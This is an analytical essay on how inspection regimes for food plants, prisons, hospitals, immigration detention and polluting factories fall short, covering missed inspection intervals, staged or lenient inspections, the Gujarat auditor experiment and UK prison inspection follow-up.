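A 2011 law requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect food factories and warehouses in the United States every three years if they are high-risk and every five if they are not. The FDA has missed these targets every year since fiscal 2018, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. In fiscal 2019, about 7 percent of high-risk sites passed their deadline without an inspection or an attempt at one. The share rose to 40 percent in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021.

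FDA officials blamed the pandemic and an earlier 35-day government shutdown. The agency was also short of inspectors, as with nursing homes, and emergencies such as food poisoning outbreaks took inspectors away from routine work. In July 2024 it had 432 investigators, nearly a quarter of whom could already retire. Training a replacement takes about two years.

Even the published totals overstate how many sites FDA inspected, because they include attempted inspections, such as when an investigator arrives to find a factory closed for the day or out of business. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that FDA counted towards its targets were attempts. Some attempts are unavoidable when visits are unannounced, and they help FDA remove defunct sites from its list. But an investigator who finds a factory closed for the day learns nothing about how it makes food, and FDA generally plans to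 return within a year.

Inspections abroad have fallen much further short. The law's target rose to 19,200 a year in 2016, but FDA averaged 917 a year from fiscal 2018 to 2023, with a high of 1,727. At FDA's average cost of $38,700 per inspection, meeting the target would cost about $743 million a year. Officials told GAO that the target was unrealistic.

Missing a target this far out of reach no longer shows whether the agency is doing well or badly. In 2023, FDA calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year would be the best number, alongside its other safety work, but it did not send the analysis to Congress or use the number in its planning. Instead it planned 1,008 for fiscal 2024, the number its staff could manage. GAO objects that this reflects how many inspections FDA can do, not how many it should do. The old target lets Congress avoid choosing between paying for 4,695 inspections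 and openly accepting fewer.

### Prison monitors without a fixed interval

European torture-prevention monitors have the opposite problem, because the treaty they work under, the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, sets no interval between visits. It requires each member country to set up a national monitor to visit prisons and other places of detention regularly. *How many visits should be conducted every year?*, guidance from the Association for the Prevention of Torture, explains that monitors are responsible for too many kinds of places to visit them all frequently. Poland's monitor, for example, had ten people for 2,600 places.

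Hardwick and Murray (2019), in *Regularity of OPCAT visits by NPMs in Europe*, surveyed national monitors about their visits to adult prisons, and 18 replied. In 2017, seven visited 10 percent or fewer of their country's prisons, and another seven visited more than 30 percent. One visited none, while another made 21 visits to 13 prisons. Average intervals between visits to the same prison ranged from 12 to 71 months. Only six monitors had a policy on how often to visit, and together they ranked the time since the last visit as the least important factor in choosing where to go.

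Some of this variation reflects a choice between frequent visits and thorough ones. In 2017, two of the monitors visited 37 and 38 percent of their prisons. One spent an average of 68 person-days on each visit and returned about every 30 months. The other spent fewer than six and returned about every 14 months. Either approach could be reasonable, but without a maximum interval between visits, nobody can say that a prison is overdue. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a monitor that visits few prisons has chosen to be thorough or has stopped doing its job.

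Hardwick and Murray wanted to know whether more frequent visits did more good. Twelve monitors judged whether prisons had improved since the last visit, across 81 visits, and no pattern emerged. Hardwick and Murray concluded that a minimum frequency for every prison may not be helpful. Their evidence is weak, though, because the monitors were rating prisons they had themselves tried to improve and had no common measure of progress, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

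### Fixed intervals or risk-based scheduling

An inspector who postpones a routine visit to a well-run home to investigate a report of abuse at another has probably made a sound decision. Risk-based scheduling applies the same reasoning to the whole timetable by sending inspectors more often to places where they expect to find harm. KFF's figures suggest how much this could achieve. Inspectors found immediate jeopardy, the most serious level of danger to residents, at 27 percent of homes with low staffing and 10 percent of homes with high staffing.

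Leaving out the homes that look safe would be risky, since one in ten of the well-staffed homes in the same figures had put residents in immediate jeopardy. Risk scores also depend partly on past inspections, so they become less reliable as inspections lapse.

Regular visits may also improve behaviour before inspectors arrive. From experience in the United Kingdom, Hardwick and Murray suggest that prisons make most of their improvements before an unannounced visit, because they know that inspectors will return and publish a report. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. If they are right, a home has less reason to stay safe when it knows that its low risk score will keep inspectors away.

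Letting inspectors put the riskiest places first may change little. When CMS told states in November 2021 to prioritize nursing homes with bad records, most of those homes saw little benefit. Two years later, the average interval between inspections was 20.7 months for one-star homes and 21.5 months for five-star homes. The exception was the 88 homes under special federal scrutiny, whose average interval fell from over 13.5 months to less than 10.5, still well above the six months the rules require for them.

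The FDA has separate legal deadlines for inspecting high-risk and lower-risk sites, and its shortage of investigators delayed inspections more at lower-risk sites. In fiscal 2021, 49 percent of high-risk sites were not inspected by their deadline, compared with 74 percent of lower-risk sites. From fiscal 2024, the agency rescheduled lower-risk inspections so that investigators could get to overdue high-risk sites first. It still measures itself against the five-year limit for lower-risk sites, so the resulting delays remain visible.

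Another option is to keep the interval and shorten some visits. In April 2024 CMS announced a trial of shorter inspections for homes with consistently good records. In the example of 300 homes, suppose 100 qualify and their inspections take 40 percent of the usual time. The state then needs 160 full inspections a year and 80 short ones, which take as much time as 32 full ones. That is equivalent to 192 full inspections, exactly what its inspectors can do, so every home could be inspected within 15 months. The shorter inspections would still have to catch homes that had begun to decline.

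The best rule is probably to set a maximum interval between inspections for every institution and use risk to decide the order and length of visits within it. The evidence doesn't show what the maximum should be. *Nursing Home Oversight Trends* cites several studies linking regulation to better care, but those it describes mostly concern enforcement and staffing standards, not the time between visits. If inspectors must exceed the limit, the agency should publish who decided to postpone the visit and what the inspectors did instead. Otherwise, an agency that has fallen behind can later claim it was setting priorities.

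### Early signs of a lapse

Most of the warning signs appear before the backlog is large:

- Inspectors complete fewer visits each month than the number of institutions divided by the interval in months. For 300 homes and a 15-month limit, they need 20. This is the earliest sign, because a shortfall is visible in its first month.
- Posts are vacant, or the people in them are not yet qualified to inspect alone. Virginia does not count a new inspector towards its full capacity until she has passed the federal test and is ready to work independently.
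- More institutions are approaching the limit without a date for a visit. Virginia tracks homes between 12 and 15.9 months for this reason.
- Complaints and emergencies take a growing share of inspectors' time, and cancelled routine visits don't get a new date.
- The longest wait keeps growing while the number of overdue institutions stays the same, which suggests that inspectors are avoiding the difficult cases.
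- The agency changes what it counts. It may include attempted visits, waive the inspections it missed or move the date by which it promised to catch up. Each change may have a good reason, but the agency should also publish the figures on the old basis so that outsiders can see whether inspections really improved.

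## Getting a true picture: notice, access and who pays

Inspectors can arrive on time and still leave with a false picture. The institution may have tidied up for the visit. Its managers may decide what the inspectors see and who is listening when they question a resident. Or the institution may pay the inspectors, who risk losing next year's work if they report what they found. In each case the visit counts towards coverage and takes the institution off the backlog, so the problem doesn't show up in either figure.

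### How hospitals change while inspectors are present

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. The inspection takes a week, and a hospital that loses its accreditation can face closure, according to AcademyHealth. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits to test whether patients do better while inspectors are in the building. Using Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, they compared death rates within 30 days of admission for patients admitted during the inspection week and those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

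Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 admissions. The Rheumatologist gives the relative fall as 1.5 percent, which is smaller than the raw rates imply, presumably because it accounts for differences between patients. The effect was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.74).

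These hospitals admitted about 900,000 Medicare patients a year, so keeping up the inspection-week standard all year might prevent around 3,500 deaths (confidence interval 270 to 6,700). This estimate assumes that staff could sustain that standard for a full year.

Admissions and lengths of stay did not change, so hospitals did not get this result by turning patients away. It is less clear what staff did differently. Miller notes in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect does not seem related to what inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that staff were more vigilant. Jena called an inspection "an enormous fire drill" and told Medical Xpress that it could as easily have distracted staff and harmed patients.

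The change occurred even though these visits were unannounced. Withholding notice stops managers from preparing beforehand, but everyone in the hospital knows within hours that inspectors have arrived. If hospitals also improved in the weeks before a visit because they guessed it was coming, the comparison understates the effect. The difference in deaths is too small to make a dangerous hospital look like a good one. But inspectors see things like blocked corridors and hand-washing, which staff can improve much more quickly than a death rate.

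### Why unannounced visits are often predictable

AcademyHealth reports that hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness", which is easier when they know roughly when the inspectors will come. Suppose the inspectors choose a month at random from the 19th to the 36th after their last visit. The hospital has nothing to prepare for in the first 18 months. The chance of a visit in the 19th month is 1 in 18. If nobody has come after 33 months, the chance for the next month is 1 in 3, and if nobody has come after 35, a visit in the 36th is certain.

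The 15-month limit between inspections prevents long gaps, but it also lets a nursing home estimate from its last inspection date when to prepare for the next. Inspectors could make visits unpredictable by giving every home a 1 in 15 chance of one each month, regardless of how recently they had been there. The average gap would be 15 months, but about 13 percent of homes would wait more than 30 months.

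A better compromise is to keep the maximum interval and add a few random visits. In the earlier example of 300 homes and 20 routine inspections a month, three extra visits to homes chosen at random would increase inspections by 15 percent. Each home would have a 1 percent chance of an extra visit every month, or about 11 percent over a year, even if inspectors had visited the week before.

### The case for announcing a visit

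*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) combined a review of earlier research with an exploratory study in nursing homes. It found that unannounced inspections did not reveal more risks, or different ones, although inspectors usually assume that they will find more if they arrive without warning. Unannounced inspections did give inspectors a better view of the care that residents received, and they reduced the burden of inspection on the homes. Announced inspections were better for assessing how a home was organised and whether it had the conditions for good care.

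One possible explanation is that most serious risks in a nursing home are hard to hide at short notice. A home that is short of nurses will still be short of them a few days later. Managers can more easily change how quickly staff answer a call bell or how they speak to residents, but an inspector sees these things only by watching care. An exploratory study could also easily miss a moderate difference in the number of risks, so the result is weak evidence that notice is harmless.

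Giving notice of an inspection also has practical benefits. The manager and the person who keeps the records will be there, and inspectors can read documents before they arrive. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may find the place closed, as the FDA's investigators sometimes do. A manager who has had time to find the records may also spend the visit discussing problems instead of looking for files.

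Inspectors can keep some of these benefits without giving a date. For example, they could ask 60 institutions for the same records every spring and visit only 30 of them, at unpredictable times. Each manager would then know that there was an even chance of a visit that year, but not when it would happen.

### What inspectors can see: immigration detention

Advance notice matters less if inspectors have no time to look around and no chance to talk to people alone. Inspections of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detention facilities had both problems when the inspector general of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), reviewed them in 2017. ICE held about 35,000 people in 211 facilities subject to these inspections. A private company, the Nakamoto Group, inspected about 100 facilities a year under contract. ICE's Office of Detention Oversight, which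 is separate from the branch that runs detention, inspected about 30.

DHS OIG's *ICE’s Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018) compares the two.

| | Contractor | ICE's Office of Detention Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Standards checked | 39 to 42 | 15 or 16 |
| Inspectors on a visit | 3 to 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Standards per inspector | About 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Time on site | 3 days | 3 days |
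| Detainees interviewed | 85 to 100 reported | 10 to 40 |
| Deficiencies at the same 29 facilities, fiscal 2016 | 209 | 475 |

The contractor's standards had more than 650 elements. On a full team of five, one inspector assessed medical care and the other four checked the rest. If each of the four worked three eight-hour days and did nothing else, they would have had about nine minutes for each element. But they also had to interview detainees, brief the facility's staff and start writing their report. The medical inspector had 20 checklists to complete, each requiring 10 to 20 patient records.

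Some inspectors saved time by asking the staff. These inspectors did not check the records when employees told them that drivers had commercial licences, and they asked an admissions officer about the law library. ICE employees told DHS OIG that the contractor's inspections were "very, very, very difficult to fail", and one official suggested that the inspections were useless.

The contract required inspectors to hold private conversations with individual detainees, including those who did not speak English, but DHS OIG saw none. Inspectors mostly spoke to groups in dormitories or common areas, in front of facility staff, and asked four or five basic questions. They chose whom to interview by first asking who spoke English, and on one inspection a guard translated. Detainees are unlikely to complain about a guard who is present, and even less likely if that guard is translating. The Office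 of Detention Oversight interviewed people one at a time away from staff, used telephone interpreters and spoke to everyone in segregation, where people are held apart from other detainees. It identified several deficiencies that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The ICE office found more than twice as many deficiencies as the contractor while checking fewer than half as many standards, or about six times as many per standard checked. Some of this gap may arise because the office concentrated on standards where failures do the most harm, which may also be where failures are common, or because the teams counted deficiencies differently. DHS OIG watched only two inspections by each team. However, the National Immigrant Justice Center, an advocacy group, said the findings mirrored many of those in a 2015 report, for which it and another group had analysed ICE's inspection records.

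ICE could have checked fewer standards more thoroughly. A hundred visits by four people for three days take 1,200 working days, and 30 more thorough visits by six or seven people, also for three days, take about 585. Assuming the inspectors cost the same, the combined total would cover about 90 of the more thorough visits. More than half of the standards would go unchecked, unless ICE checked different standards in different years.

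Managers knew in advance when either team was coming, and ICE field staff said this let facilities change their practices temporarily to pass. ICE replied that unannounced inspections were difficult because the office reviewed documents before each visit, though it had shortened the notice. ICE also agreed to reconsider how much the contractor had to check and to hire staff to review the contractor's work, with a target date of July 2019. The findings therefore describe the inspections of 2017 and may not apply today.

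A third group of monitors worked inside the facilities. At the end of 2017, ICE had 35 of them covering 54 facilities. They recorded 6,216 deficiencies in fiscal 2017, more than 100 per facility, while the contractor had found about seven per inspection at the 29 facilities in the comparison. Many of the monitors' entries were probably small or repeated, so the totals are not comparable, but someone who checks the kitchen every week will notice problems that a team can miss in three days. The monitors worked for the same branch of ICE that ran detention, which gave them access but made them somewhat less independent.

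### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The contractor also worked for that branch of ICE, which paid it and could decline to renew its contract. DHS OIG blamed the workload, unclear instructions and careless work. It did not test whether the contractor was lenient in order to keep its client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of changing who chose and paid the auditors.

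In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's most polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's water and air, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results.

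The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work, and some were probably writing down readings they had never taken. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned 233 plants to the new system at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

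- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew the auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a fund raised for the study. This was enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges went back without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
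- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied, so they could combine scores for different pollutants. They averaged the scores for six water pollutants, averaged the scores for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and under-reporting pushed the score below zero.

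At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings could be checked. About 56 percent of the repeat readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported nearly 85 percent as compliant. This gap of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false reports. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80 percent smaller.

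Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking too good. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported that 73 percent of plants emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Repeat checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants in that range, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks, so some false reporting continued.

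Plants in both groups knew when the auditors were coming and could have turned on their filters for the day. That might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and those from the unannounced repeat checks. It can't easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, or why the gap shrank under the new system, where plants also knew the dates.

Better auditors do not seem to explain the result either. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant could not replace them and someone might check their work.

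### Whether the factories became cleaner

Honest reports are useful only if they change what happens at the plant. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of this came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution, which hides that difference.

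The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so once it could trust the reports, the worst polluters had more reason to clean up than plants slightly over the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raise the estimated average reduction. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

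### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment does not show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant under that system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test each part separately. There is weaker evidence on two parts, accuracy pay and repeat checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Nothing else in the system changed then, but the researchers had not assigned accuracy pay at random. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a repeat check at one of their other clients, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

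The parts probably depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, lenient auditors will attract work even when someone checks a few of their readings. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, an auditor assigned at random will skip the sampling. And without repeat checks, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor.

Gujarat later adopted only some of the package. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, did not give its required approval until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), written by the organisation that supported the experiment, found that the repeat checks had still not started four years after the court's approval. Officials read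 through the audit reports themselves. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the checks. The report does not list an accuracy bonus among the changes.

The 80 percent fall in false reports therefore may not apply to Gujarat's current system. A plant can no longer dismiss an auditor for an honest report, but an auditor who invents a reading is much less likely to be caught. Repeat checks are also how the regulator would learn whether the rest of the system is working.

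Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, considered similar systems but did not adopt them. Neither had an existing group of outside auditors, and in 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance. India's national Environment Audit Rules took effect in August 2025. They provide for random assignment of auditors and are meant to supplement the existing regulators, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of powers could undermine the auditors' credibility.

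The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubts that Gujarat needed an expensive experiment to learn that auditors are more honest when the firms they audit don't choose and pay them. He argues that almost anything would have looked better than the old system, and some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. He accepts that the study helped overcome resistance inside the regulator. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size and the factories' response were not. The old system was also less unusual than he implies, since companies in many countries choose and pay their own financial auditors.

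### The case for letting the client pay

Client-paid audits exist partly because governments can't afford enough inspectors. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues defend outside auditing because regulators often lack the resources to keep up with growing industries. It also seems fair for polluters to pay for the inspections their pollution makes necessary. Fees can be more reliable than taxes, too, which is why medical laboratory inspections continued during the 2025 US government shutdown.

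Clients can pay for audits without controlling them. Under Gujarat's 2015 rules, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. They have little influence because they can't reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Honest audits will still cost more, however. The flat fee in the experiment was 21,000 rupees (about $420), which was more than plants had been paying and did not include the cost of the repeat checks.

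A disadvantage of random assignment is that the auditor may know little about the industry and has to learn the plant from scratch. An auditor who returns to the same plant already knows where the waste pipes run and which excuses the manager gave last year. A regulator can reduce this problem by drawing only from auditors qualified for that type of plant, or by keeping the same auditor at a plant for two or three years, provided the plant has no say in either decision.

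Paying inspectors with public money does not guarantee strict inspection. Tuijn (2014), in *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors*, found that inspectors at the Dutch health inspectorate systematically judged similar institutions differently, and tended to judge them more favourably than the inspectorate's own standards allowed. These inspectors did not depend on the institutions for their next contract, but they may have been reluctant to give bad news to people they had just met, or may have wanted to stay on good terms with an institution they would visit again.

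### Checks that reveal a staged or softened inspection

The best check is to have different people repeat a random sample of inspections, without warning and soon after the first visit. The sample must be random because an inspector who knows which visits will be repeated can be careful on those alone. Under Gujarat's 20 percent rule, an auditor who invented five readings had about a 67 percent chance of having at least one of them repeated, and an auditor who invented ten had an 89 percent chance.

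A single mismatch between a first inspection and a repeat proves little, because pollution varies from day to day and a care home may have improved in a fortnight. An honest inspector's reports should sometimes be more favourable than the repeats and sometimes less. If they are nearly always more favourable, the institution may have prepared or the inspector may have been lenient. Preparation is the more likely cause if the same team gets different results on announced and unannounced visits. If two teams visit on the same day and disagree, the difference must lie in the inspectors.

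A regulator can spot some signs of an unreliable inspection without a second visit. It can plot the readings it receives and look for a cluster just inside the limit, like the one in Gujarat. It can also compare the price of an inspection with the cost of doing one properly, or divide the hours on site by the number of items on the checklist. These two calculations would have raised doubts about the Gujarat audits and the ICE contract before anyone read a report.

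Records made for other purposes can show what a place is like when nobody is inspecting. Payroll data, for example, would reveal a care home that brings in extra nurses only for the inspection. The hospital study similarly used insurance records, which included the deaths whether or not an inspector was there.

Reports should also state how the inspectors know what they claim. For interviews, they should say how many people the inspectors spoke to, in what language and who else was in the room. For everything else, they should say whether the inspectors saw it themselves or took someone's word for it. At one detention facility, DHS OIG's staff found that detainees could not dial any toll-free number, including the inspector general's complaints hotline. The facility fixed the problem on the third day of the inspection, but the contractor's checklist recorded that an inspector had got through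 from several housing units on the second day.

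## Getting findings acted on

An accurate report improves a prison only if somebody with authority and money acts on it, and that person is rarely the inspector. HM Inspectorate of Prisons, whose professional inspectors cover England and Wales, writes in its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) that it can show what needs to change but "cannot enforce it". Governors, the prison service and ministers decide how to respond, and all of them have other uses for the money.

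### What can follow a report, and who can ignore it

Inspection systems rely on five main responses to a bad report, and each leaves somebody free to do nothing.

| Response | Who has to act | How the findings can still go nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Nobody | Those in charge wait until the press loses interest |
| A reply by a set date | The minister or agency in charge | They reply on time and promise little |
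| A follow-up inspection | The inspectors | The institution puts up with a second bad report |
| Penalties | The regulator | The regulator never imposes them, or the institution treats them as a running cost |
| Closure | The regulator or minister | Neither will close a place whose residents have nowhere else to go |

Penalties and closure suit businesses better than prisons. In the Gujarat audit experiment, the plants at risk of the harshest penalties cut their pollution most. A fine on a state-run prison would come out of the same public budget that pays for its repairs, although a fine on a privately run prison would at least cost the company's owners money. Prison governors have little reason to fear closure, because closing a prison requires empty cells elsewhere, and in 2025–26 the Inspectorate still found prisoners sharing cells designed for one.

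British prisons therefore depend mostly on publication, deadlines for replies and return visits.

### Inspectors and volunteer monitors

Two bodies report on each prison. The Inspectorate published reports on full inspections of 40 adult prisons in England and Wales in the year to March 2026. Its inspectors usually spend about two weeks at a prison and score it on safety, respect, purposeful activity (work, education and training) and preparation for release.

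Volunteers from the Independent Monitoring Boards visit far more often. Their *National Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that 1,030 members on 133 boards made 37,870 visits to prisons and places of immigration detention in 2025. That is about 285 visits per board, or more than five a week.

Frequent visits let monitors see what a prison is like before and after the inspectors come. Boards reported "enormous efforts" to repair prisons ahead of inspections. In young offender institutions, they saw managers temporarily open disused areas when senior leaders visited. This supports Hardwick and Murray's suggestion that prisons make many of their improvements before inspectors arrive. But some may end when the visitors leave.

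The prison service must draft an action plan after an inspection, which can take months. HM Prison and Probation Service submitted its *Action Plan* (2026) for Maidstone prison on 17 April 2026, 127 days after the inspection ended on 11 December 2025. The inspection report had come out on 23 March. The governor could start work sooner, but for four months outsiders had no published commitments to hold the prison to.

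Monitors can raise a concern before their annual report. They must tell the Secretary of State about it promptly, according to Independent Monitoring Boards' *Wymott IMB 2024-25 annual report* (2025). But the reply may not address the concern. In November 2025, the board at Low Newton, a women's prison, wrote to the deputy head of the prisoner escort service about women who had spent hours travelling in the same vans as men. Some of the men had verbally abused them, and the women lacked adequate toilets. The response dealt mainly with whether the transport companies were meeting their contractual targets. A company can meet those targets even when a woman arrives in a soiled seat, so the response did not resolve the problem.

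In their letter *Publication of the IMB National Annual Report 2025*, ministers Timpson and Richards (2026) welcomed the boards' latest national report on 10 June, the day it came out. They had presumably read it beforehand, but a letter sent that day can't be evidence of improvements, even if ministers use it to promise some.

The boards are also short of members. *IMBs told* (voiceforcons, 2025), a blog post, put vacancies at 700 in November 2025. With 1,030 members in post at the start of that year, about 40 percent of seats would have been empty. This estimate is rough because the two counts are ten months apart and the vacancy count comes from a blog, which is a weak source. The same post reports that some boards struggle to monitor every part of their prison or finish their annual reports on time.

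It also reports that members were told to stop pursuing complaints on behalf of individual prisoners because this takes too much time. This would free them to look for problems that affect the whole prison. But volunteers without powers can often resolve a complaint about one man's lost property, whereas they can rarely reduce overcrowding.

### The Urgent Notification process

Since 2017, the Chief Inspector has had a stronger option for the worst prisons, called an Urgent Notification. It works in four steps:

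1. Within seven days of an inspection, the Chief Inspector writes to the Secretary of State for Justice, setting out why the prison needs urgent attention.
2. The Secretary of State has 28 days to reply with a plan. The public can read both letters, as HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons welcomes new urgent notification agreement* (2017) explains.
3. The prison stays under "enhanced oversight" until the government moves it to a list of past cases, which it publishes in *Urgent notification process* (2018).
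4. Inspectors return for an independent review of progress, a short visit that checks what the prison has done about their main concerns.

The Chief Inspector has some discretion over when to use the process. HM Inspectorate of Prisons lists the considerations, which include repeated poor results, the vulnerability of the people held, a failure to deal with earlier concerns and the inspectors' confidence that the prison can improve. Unlike an ordinary report, the process requires one named person to answer in public by a set date, but it gives inspectors no power over the prison's budget or staff.

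Even a simple deadline needs an agreed start date. Taylor (2026), the Chief Inspector, invoked the process for Woodhill prison in *Urgent Notification* on 17 March 2026, five days after the inspection ended. Lammy (2026), the Justice Secretary, replied in *Urgent Notification* on 15 April and said this was within the 28-day deadline, although it was 29 days after the date on Taylor's letter. The government counts from 19 March, when the letter became public. By that count it met the deadline exactly, because *Second Urgent Notification for HMP Woodhill* (2026) dates the publication of the reply and plan to 16 April. The difference did no harm here, but an agency that chooses the start date can make a late reply appear on time.

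The reply about Wandsworth prison was much later. The Chief Inspector sent his letter on 8 May 2024, so the answer was due by 5 June. On 23 July, 76 days after the letter, Davies-Jones told Parliament that the Justice Secretary would publish the reply "as soon as possible" (*Wandsworth Prison*, 2024). A general election had brought in a new government that month, which explains part of the delay. But elections are predictable, and the inspectors had no way to force a reply. An automatic consequence could help, such as requiring a minister who misses the deadline to appear before a parliamentary committee the following week.

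In 2025–26, the Chief Inspector issued four notifications, for Pentonville, Swaleside and Woodhill prisons and for Oakhill, a secure centre for children. The Inspectorate reports that all four received a public response and a plan within 28 days. The deadline is therefore working, but it applies only to the response and plan, not to fixing the problems.

Woodhill prison shows that producing a plan on time does not guarantee improvement. It received a notification in 2023 and substantial support afterwards, but in March 2026 inspectors rated it "poor" on three of their four tests and "not sufficiently good" on the fourth. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Woodhill* (2026) describes the findings as worse overall than those of 2023. The support may have done some good, since nobody knows how bad the prison would have been without it, but the notification did not fix the problems it was meant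 to fix.

*Violence and drugs* (2026), by HM Inspectorate of Prisons, reports that Woodhill's notification was the third in 18 months among the long-term high-security prisons. This emergency procedure deals with one prison at a time, so it is poorly suited to fixing a problem the prisons share. In his last annual report, the Chief Inspector, Charlie Taylor, complained that the prison service seemed more comfortable managing a crisis than steadily raising standards, and that it had not tried to learn why its best prisons succeed.

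### What inspectors find when they return

Progress reviews provide better evidence than action plans because inspectors check the results themselves, giving each concern one of four ratings, from good progress to no meaningful progress. Between March and May 2026, HM Inspectorate of Prisons returned to four men's prisons about nine months after their full inspections. The results are in *HMP Wormwood Scrubs* (2026), *HMP Wakefield* (2026), *HMP Bullingdon* and *HMP Liverpool* (2026).

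| Prison | Concerns | Good | Reasonable | Insufficient | No meaningful progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormwood Scrubs | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wakefield | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bullingdon | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Liverpool | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **5** | **7** | **13** | **8** |

Progress was good or reasonable on 12 of the 33 concerns (36 percent). Four prisons cannot represent the whole system, and inspectors do not review every prison they inspect. The ratings also measure improvement, so a prison can make good progress on violence and still be violent.

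Pentonville did better after its notification. In July 2025, inspectors found that it was illegally holding many prisoners past their release dates. When they returned in March 2026, they found good progress on leadership, the treatment of new arrivals and the management of sentences, and reasonable progress on safety, according to Inside Time's *Wormwood Scrubs and Pentonville are now safer, say inspectors*. Some improvement was likely anyway, because inspectors issue notifications when a prison is near its worst, though Woodhill shows that improvement isn't certain.

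The most impressive recovery was at Harmondsworth, an immigration removal centre near Heathrow that had received the worst inspection results of any such centre. Inspectors returned in February 2025 and found good progress on 11 of their 14 concerns, including all the priority ones. The centre had doubled its staff and refurbished much of the building. The inspectors attribute the improvement in such centres to investment as well as leadership, so Harmondsworth is evidence that a critical report can lead to improvement when the remedies are funded.

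Many prison governors cannot pay for the work that inspectors recommend, because they need permission from senior managers to spend more than £500 on a single item. Lincoln prison had waited seven years for new boilers while it spent heavily on hired ones, and Bullingdon's shortage of clinical space had lasted nine years. Sending the governor the same recommendation again would not have solved either problem, so recommendations like these need to go to whoever controls the building budget.

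Besides money, management choices and staff turnover can keep findings from being acted on. At Wormwood Scrubs, leaders made impressive progress in reducing drug use, yet about 40 percent of prisoners were still locked up during the working day. The prison still restricted contact between wings, and inspectors criticised its rigid daily timetable. Frequent changes of governor make such choices harder to revisit. Only about a dozen governors were still running the prison they had run in 2020, so the person who receives a report has often left by the next inspection.

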